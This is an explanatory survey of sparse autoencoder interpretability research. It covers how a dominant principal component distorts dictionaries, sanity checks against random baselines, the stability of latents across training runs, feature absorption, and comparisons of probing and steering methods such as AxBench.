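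### How PC1 hides reconstruction errors

If PC1 carries a share *w* of the variance, the total share that a dictionary leaves unexplained is a weighted average:

total error = *w* × error on PC1 + (1 − *w*) × error outside PC1

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly because mistakes on it are so costly. Setting the error on PC1 to zero gives

error outside PC1 ≈ total error / (1 − *w*)

If PC1 carries 97% of the variance (*w* = 0.97) and a dictionary explains 99.6% of the total, the dictionary misses 0.4% of the total variance but about 13% of the variance outside PC1 (0.004 / 0.03). This calculation treats all the error as lying outside PC1, an approximation that was accurate to within 0.2% in the models Delisle and Tan measured.

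Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B are the extreme case, explaining 99.96% of the total variance but missing 33% of the variance outside PC1. Almost all the information about the text is probably outside PC1, so a reader who saw only the first figure would wrongly think that almost nothing was left to name.

A dominant direction affects some public dictionaries more than others. The median error outside PC1 was 2.1 times the total error for the Gemma 3 suite, but at most 1.05 times for the Gemma 2 suite, a Llama suite and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. Normalisation explains some of the difference. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio was 10.9 in the original activation space and 1.03 after normalising each activation.

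For Qwen's own dictionaries, the median ratio was almost 99 with all tokens included. Qwen had excluded extremely long activations from training, and leaving out about 0.8% of tokens brought the ratio close to 1 at the early and middle layers. These dictionaries can still be good on ordinary tokens, but they reconstruct a few tokens very poorly.

### Ways to handle PC1

Delisle and Tan tried several remedies. The results for GPT-2 come from separate experiments, so the starting values differ slightly.

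| Remedy | Top 50 latents that recur | Variance outside PC1 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Add an L1 penalty | 6.4% → 94.9% | 13.9% → 13.9% |
| Start one latent on PC1 | 5.5% → 68% | 14.9% → 16.5% |
| Remove PC1 before training and add it back | 5.5% → 73% | 14.1% → 13.7% |
| Leave PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking | 5.5% → 77.5% | 14.1%, unchanged |

The L1 penalty helps by penalizing cancellation. In the example above, the single aligned latent has a total value of 100, while each pair has a total of 200. TopK and JumpReLU don't use this penalty, so they lack its pressure to represent PC1 in one particular way.

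However, the penalty didn't concentrate PC1 in a single latent. In GPT-2, it raised the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to about 1,300, and the share of them that recurred from 3% to 72%. Partly aligned latents still made up nearly three quarters of the top 50. The penalty therefore makes the latents more repeatable, but many of the important ones still mix PC1 with something else.

Initializing one latent along PC1 reduced the typical number of latents partly aligned with it from 65 to one. Reconstruction got worse, perhaps because the number of latents in use also fell, from about 2,860 to 2,110.

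The most direct solution is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the models with the reversal, this raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the others. This probably happens because a standard autoencoder uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1 on tokens with massive activations, which leaves almost none for the rest of the vector.

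Leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking makes the top latents about as repeatable as retraining would. It doesn't improve the reconstruction, but it is the obvious choice for a dictionary that already exists.

### Do the top latents get better descriptions?

Delisle and Tan also computed auto-interpretation scores for the 100 most important latents, using two language models alternately to write and test the descriptions. Removing PC1 raised the scores in all five of the most affected models. In GPT-2, the AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.73 with one model writing the descriptions and from 0.67 to 0.72 with the other. Scores for randomly chosen latents changed much less, so the gain comes mainly from a change in which latents rank highest.

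The gain was less consistent on harder examples, in which a similar latent was active but the one being described wasn't. When one of the two models wrote the descriptions, AUC changed by between −0.01 and 0.08. Some of the new descriptions may therefore be too broad to tell similar latents apart.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing PC1 lowered the AUC from 0.83 to about 0.74. The model's 62 partly aligned latents are active almost only on the first token, so a description such as "start of the text" would predict all of them well. But only 3% of them recur in another run. They had good descriptions even though they were arbitrary pieces of one direction.

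### Whitening before training

Whitening equalizes the variance in every direction at once. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B before training autoencoders on them. In their two-dimensional simulation, the sparsest dictionary could miss the true directions before whitening but matched them afterwards, much as varimax does in the two-source example.

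| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The improvement in probing suggests that single latents match known concepts better after whitening. The evidence from probe perturbation is weaker. Whitening more than quadrupled the score for ReLU autoencoders, but it was still below the score TopK autoencoders got without whitening, and the small gain for TopK could be due to chance.

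Whitening also amplifies directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise, and Saraswatula and Klindt suggest this as a reason for the worse reconstruction. Some of the extra error may also fall on PC1. When Delisle and Tan tried a milder form of whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B, the total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value, but the error outside PC1 fell by 39%. Removing PC1 instead lowered the error outside PC1 by 38% and reduced the total error as well. They compared the two methods only on reconstruction, so it is unclear whether whitening also makes the most important latents recur.

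### When PC1 deserves its own name

The reversal doesn't occur in every model or layer. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where PC1 has a smaller share of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred without any remedy. So did 96% in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1's share is only 11%. The short texts in these experiments, at most 128 tokens each, probably exaggerate the problem, because first tokens make up a larger share of the tokens in short texts. For a public Pythia-160M dictionary, PC1's share of the variance was 88% with 128-token texts and 33% with texts of about 2,000 tokens.

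Removing PC1 also leaves most of the dictionary as unstable as before. Across all latents, only 44% to 68% recurred after the removal. Removing more components doesn't seem to help much. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4% to 86%, while removing two to fifty components gave 74% to 90%.

For naming, it is probably best to give a direction this dominant one coefficient and one name, and to train the dictionary on the rest of the activation. Splitting the direction across the dictionary produces dozens of latents whose names would describe the same signal mixed with arbitrary parts of other directions.

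The dominant direction may have a dull name. In Pythia-1.4B, the projection on PC1 correlates above 0.999 with activation length but predicts model uncertainty and token frequency very poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each token's PC1 value with the overall mean raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, while using the mean for the token's position left it at 2.60. "First token of the text" is therefore a good name for PC1 in that model. The name would be incomplete in Qwen-2.5-7B, where using the mean for each position still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

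## Do high scores show that the named features are the model's own?

In Llama-3.1-8B, dozens of latents had accurate descriptions even though they were arbitrary pieces of one dominant direction. A high auto-interpretation score therefore doesn't show that a latent corresponds to something the language model learned. To test these scores, researchers have computed them in cases where they know the right answer or have made part of the system random. They have also retrained autoencoders to see which latents reappear.

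### Data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions:

*x* = Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

*f*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *b*ᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and *c*ᵢ is its strength, which is usually close to 1. About 20 features are active at a time. The researchers trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data. They tried TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which picks the largest latents across a batch of activations rather than for each activation.

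In the simpler version of the data, every feature was active equally often. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in about 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%, yet all explained about 71% of the variance. The share of variance a dictionary explains is therefore poor evidence of how many true features it contains.

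The percentages are low partly because every feature counts equally, however rare it is. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. With frequencies spread like this, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK may therefore have missed very little of the activity. The other designs missed a lot of it, and most of their latents must point in directions that match no true feature.

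It is hard to say how well these results carry over to a language model. The artificial data are easier in some ways, because the features are independent and add up without noise, but they are also more crowded. If 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, about 40 inactive features will have projections above 1 through interference. The same calculation gives about five for a space the size of Gemma 2 2B's, with 73,728 features of which 160 are active. Crowding can't fully explain the results, though, because TopK recovered nearly everything in the simpler version, which was equally crowded.

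The data also contain no dense features. Even the most common feature is active only 6% of the time, so the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders can recover dense directions, which are the hardest to name.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial features are correlated. Their score was the average of each true feature's highest cosine with any latent. TopK with 20 active latents scored 0.64, while BatchTopK with 100 scored 0.49, although both explained about 89% of the variance. TopK's advantage may not extend to real activations, where partly random versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version as partly random versions of the other designs came to theirs.

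### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three baselines that each restrict what the autoencoder can learn:

- The frozen decoder has random writing directions that never change. Its encoder trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random writing directions, but they can move as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
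- The frozen encoder has random reading directions. Only its thresholds and its decoder train.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
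| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did well on all three. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but was poor at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but lost 13 points on probing with five latents. The abstract doesn't specify which baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, but the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

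"Match" is also too strong a word for many of the results. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even with only three runs of each.

Some of the close results on editing come from layers where the test barely works. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact (moving Paris to Japan, say) and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama, so we can learn very little from a baseline with a similar score there. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 at layer 12 is much more impressive.

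### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has 64% of its squared length along that starting point, which leaves 36% free to point anywhere else:

new direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

If the learned part points along the model's direction for French, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's space. The sum of several latents can align more closely. If ten latents with different random starts all learn the French direction and are active together, their learned parts add up to a length of 6, while their random parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 2.5. The sum has a cosine of 0.92 with the French direction.

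Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true feature is less than one in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a single latent that writes almost exactly along the feature, but a group of latents could still write along it together, or an encoder could still detect it.

They also tested a tighter limit, a minimum cosine of 0.95, which leaves only 10% of the squared length free. The variance explained fell from 79% to 69%, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. The freedom of the writing directions therefore explains only part of the baseline's success.

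The encoder probably explains more of the decoder baselines' high interpretability. A latent's name describes when it is active, which the encoder determines. Both baselines train their encoders without restriction, so their latents can learn to detect real properties of the text. If a latent has learned to detect legal text, "legal text" is an accurate name for its activity, even if its decoder direction is random. The high interpretability is therefore less surprising than the phrase "random baseline" suggests.

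The frozen encoder is the better test of names because its latents have random reading directions. Only about 30% of these latents had an auto-interpretation score above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and guessing gives 0.5. In this case, the score can be used to distinguish learned activity from random activity, but evidently not to determine whether the writing directions are learned.

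Probing and editing are less discriminating tests, partly because both search the dictionary for latents that work. Probing picks the latent that best separates two groups of texts, and a dictionary of more than 70,000 random latents will usually contain one that does so fairly well. The editing test trains a mask that selects which latents to change. A good result shows that a suitable set of latents exists, but it provides little evidence about whether a typical latent's name is accurate.

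Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. This seems worthwhile, because a probing accuracy of 0.72 is much less impressive when a baseline with a frozen decoder reaches 0.69.

### Language models that have learned nothing

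A more drastic test is to make the language model itself random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
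- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as in the trained model
- the same, except that the input and output embeddings kept their trained values
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent from its top examples. It then read texts with some tokens marked and judged, using only the description, whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

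For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively low, so the scores do distinguish them from the trained model. Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. The gap narrows as the models get larger, which is unfortunate because people most want to understand the larger models.

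A random transformer can produce these results because it still assigns a fixed vector to each token, and the residual stream carries this vector through every layer. In the model that had not started training, one latent at layer 4 responds to the word "papers". The name "papers" is correct, since a reader could use it to predict the latent's activity on new text. But the model hasn't learned anything about papers, and the latent can distinguish the word only because its input vector differs from those of other words.

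Rare words also produce the sparse structure that autoencoders are trained to find. Suppose activations have the form *x* = *Dz*, where *z* holds sparse sources and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse sources intact. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. They also suggest that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they found some support for this in small simulations. They leave open which explanation matters more.

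The control fits the first explanation. Each occurrence of a word gets a new random vector, so the activations no longer contain a consistent signal for that word, and the descriptions stop working.

### Telling learned features from words

To see whether the latents differed in kind, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens.

In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it was usually lower and didn't increase in this way. In the randomised Pythia-6.9B, latents that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions, while some such latents in the trained model had good ones.

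That last group is the best evidence in the study that the trained model's latents reflect learning. A simple improvement would be to report scores separately for latents that respond to one token and those that respond to many, because an average over all latents hides the difference.

Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't show that an autoencoder has found learned computations, and they recommend random models as a routine baseline. They explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A random model is less likely to pass tests that change the model's output, because it makes no sensible predictions for an edit to change.

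### How top examples mislead

Some of the published examples have labels that are clearly wrong. One latent in a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B has a label about people or entities with possessions or authority, but the active token in its top three examples is "Stark", from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model apparently assigned a common meaning to examples that share only a piece of spelling. Another latent, active on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders", got a vague label about proper nouns associated with religion or technology.

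Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences in one collection of text that most strongly activated a neuron or direction often seemed to share a simple concept, but the top sentences from another collection suggested a different one. This happened partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A direction that responds to something complicated can look simple if only one kind of text in the collection strongly activates it.

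Auto-interpretation scoring gives some protection against this illusion because it tests the description on other text. But if that text comes from the same collection, it may have the same gaps. A stricter test would use one collection, such as news articles, to write the description and another, such as computer code or conversations, to score it.

### Training the autoencoder again

If a latent is a unit of the language model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should learn it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of TopK autoencoders that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

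Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match them. They used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

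By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduces the share of latents that appear in just one of them. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each one still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results much better than one that falls to zero.

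Unshared latents scored lower on auto-interpretation on average, but many still scored well. One latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary has a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responds to something else. Someone with only the second dictionary might never learn that the first latent existed. By contrast, a latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often" appeared in both dictionaries, with a cosine of 0.97 and almost the same description.

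Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but that nobody should treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a model by checking every feature, but less serious for someone who only wants to know whether a particular latent's label is accurate.

### Which latents come back?

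An average over the whole dictionary doesn't show which latents to trust, so Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each latent has a similar one in another run. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, again requiring a cosine of at least 0.7.

The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These figures look much better than the 30% for Llama 3 8B, but they come from a smaller model, a dictionary of only 16,384 latents and a looser matching rule.

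The design of the autoencoder also makes a large difference:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more repeatable, perhaps partly because the penalty discourages latents from cancelling one another along PC1.

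TopK was the least stable design here, although it recovered by far the most features in the artificial data. More stable designs therefore don't always recover more of the true features. An autoencoder might find the same wrong directions on every run, perhaps because its penalty favours them. Alternatively, the artificial data may leave out whatever makes TopK unstable on real activations.

More training doesn't remove all the unstable latents. Their share in the TopK autoencoders fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

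Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. This is compatible with the earlier finding that latents partly aligned with PC1 are both important and unstable, because those latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary.

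Stable and unstable latents also tend to have different kinds of names. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. A name like "the letters 'ung' inside a word" is therefore more suspect than a name for a grammatical construction, even if both have high scores.

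Researchers may be able to spot the doubtful latents from a single run rather than dozens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single-run statistic it calls neighbor crowding predicted stability in Pythia-70M better than the five other statistics it compared. The study used only three random seeds for each setting, and it would also be useful to test the result in larger models.

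### The same space with different axes

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many possible axes within a subspace that recurs in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They found the subspace that best captured the directions of the unstable latents from one run. It captured those from other runs almost as well, although few individual latents matched across runs.

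The same pattern appeared in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly on every run. The latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found similar planes. Twenty directions in a plane are so close together that many different sets of latents can reconstruct them about equally well. This is much like the rotation problem in factor analysis.

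The artificial example shows that crowded subspaces are enough to cause instability, but they may not be the main cause in GPT-2. The subspace of unstable latents there has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full 768, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so subspaces from different runs would overlap a good deal by chance. The stronger evidence is that even the leading few directions from one run describe the unstable latents of another run well. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises from a crowded subspace.

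If they are right, some names should apply to a subspace instead of a single latent. A reader could say that a group of latents together tracks certain word fragments, without claiming that the model has a separate unit for each one. Sun's workshop paper reports a similar result for dense latents.

Another option is to keep only the latents that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed duplicates and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variance as a standard autoencoder, did about as well on *SAEBench* and contained far fewer unstable latents. Training several autoencoders to get one takes a lot of compute, but a modest number of runs was enough.

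Rerunning the method also detects the failure that Heap and colleagues found. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, very few latents were stable across runs, although auto-interpretation scores could still be high. It is slightly puzzling that latents for single words fail to recur, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, so each run may have grouped the tokens differently.

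## Do the names predict and control what the model does?

A latent can recur in every training run and have an accurate description without being useful for anything. Researchers have mostly tried to use named directions to detect a concept in a model's activations, change the model's behaviour, or discover things nobody had thought to look for. Since 2025, several groups have compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for these purposes. The simpler methods were usually better at detection and control, while discovery is harder to score.

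### Directions that come with a name

The main alternatives to autoencoder directions are supervised directions, which researchers compute from labelled examples. To compute the simplest kind, the difference of means, they average the activations on texts with a concept and on texts without it, then subtract one average from the other. A linear probe instead learns the weights that best separate the two groups. In both methods the labels determine the direction's name in advance, whereas an autoencoder produces thousands of directions that someone has to name afterwards.

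If a researcher in the two-source example sorts texts into legal and non-legal groups that are equally French, the difference of means gives the writing direction, (1, 0), while a probe would learn something close to the reading direction, (1, −0.75). So of two supervised directions both named "legal", one can be better for steering and the other for detection.

The name can also be wrong, because the direction includes everything that differs between the two groups, not only the property the researcher named. If the French source averages 0.5 higher in the legal texts, the difference of means is (1.3, 0.4), and adding it to an activation makes the text more French as well as more legal.

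Supervised methods also find only concepts that somebody has labelled. An autoencoder isn't limited to labelled concepts, but its dictionary may have no latent for a given concept, or one with the wrong name.

### Detection on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They mainly used activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. Their autoencoder probes were sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents. The five baselines, which included ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, used the dense activation directly.

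If researchers try enough methods, some will do best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result would be slightly worse than without those probes as an option.

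Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, with only 5% of examples in one class, or with up to half the training labels flipped. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more in these difficult conditions, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to overfit.

They also did worse when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. One latent, described as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase, so an accurate name would have to mention English.

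Some other names were wrong. The best latent for a task about Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

Anthropic had earlier reported that autoencoder probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest value, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes performed best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more of the text.

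Better autoencoders haven't clearly helped. The researchers found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend across eight designs released in 2023 and 2024. They warn in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose one task of practical importance, detecting when a user asks a chat model for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick the model into complying, and the test used jailbreaks that were absent from training. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

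A linear probe on the dense activations was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data but was clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information, since a linear probe trained on its reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts. The rest of the result is hard to interpret. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many features and the autoencoder should not have a single latent for it. Or the model may have a feature that the autoencoder failed to learn. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

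Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the results, thinks they are weaker evidence about autoencoders than they seem. He argues that even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not make a probe on a few latents generalise better than a dense one. This seems right to me, because a method that starts without labelled examples of the concept adds little when those examples are easy to get.

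### Why "starts with S" skips "short"

A latent can also fail as a detector because another latent activates in its place on some cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this with a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 activates on most words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when active with the share of S-words it activates on, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe can read its first letter from the activation.

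On "short", a different latent, 1085, is active, and it responds to variants of that word. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S-words, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on this by giving it prompts that ask for a word's first letter. Removing latent 1085 damaged the answer for "short" far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the S direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect. Latent 1085, the "short" latent, had therefore absorbed the first-letter information, which they call feature absorption.

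The sparsity penalty causes the "starts with S" latent to stay off even when its direction is present. In the simplest case, the "starts with S" and "short" directions are at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents would each have a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activation with a value of 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the "short" latent represents both directions and the "starts with S" latent stays off.

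Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in artificial data with four features. One was active 25% of the time, and another was active 5% of the time but only when the first was too. The autoencoder learned a latent for the first feature that switched off whenever the second was present, so the latent's density would be about 20% instead of 25%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four.

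Absorption probably matters most for common properties, because a common property occurs alongside many rarer ones, and the latent for each rarer property can fire in place of the common one in a few cases. Auto-interpretation scores are unlikely to reveal these missed cases, because the top examples include only text where the latent is active, and random text seldom contains the words it misses. The name "starts with S" can therefore score well despite dozens of unlisted exceptions, and for a latent named "deception", the exceptions could be the cases that matter.

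Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had already described, is less harmful. One dictionary has one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and a second for words starting with uppercase "L". Together they cover all words starting with the letter, and both names are correct. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by adding latents to a probe one at a time and looking for a jump in the F1 score. For L, the jump came with the second latent.

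They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity didn't remove it. Smith and colleagues think the later Matryoshka design has made substantial progress against absorption. In that design, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct activations by itself, which presumably forces a general latent to cover "short" when no specific latent is available.

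### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of methods for controlling a model. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts are the automatic descriptions of public autoencoder latents, so the dictionary has a latent named for each one.

For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and Gemma wrote ordinary responses without it. The supervised methods learned from 144 of these examples. The detection test also included hard negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

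Wu and colleagues tested steering by giving Gemma ordinary instructions while adding the concept's direction to its activations. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. They used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

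| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

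LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect and steer. Prompting means asking the model to include the concept.

The two autoencoder rows in the table are the most informative about names. Choosing the latent by labelled examples instead of its description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but the descriptions led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results are partly due to the quality of the descriptions.

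However, a method that counted words in the text scored 0.914, so the detection task didn't require much understanding. The supervised methods may also have had an unfair advantage. One model wrote the positive examples and another wrote most of the negative ones, so a method that learned to recognise the models' writing styles would have got some answers right.

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but one of the worst at steering. The difference of means was also good at detection, and among the single directions only ReFT-r1 was better at steering. This is the result we would expect from the two-source example if probes learn reading directions and the difference of means finds writing directions.

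### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. A latent's description comes from the text that activates it, but some latents mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly affect the output.

To tell them apart, the researchers list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction raises most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how likely the model then is to produce a token from the list. Latents rarely score highly on both. High input scores are common in early layers, and high output scores are common in late ones.

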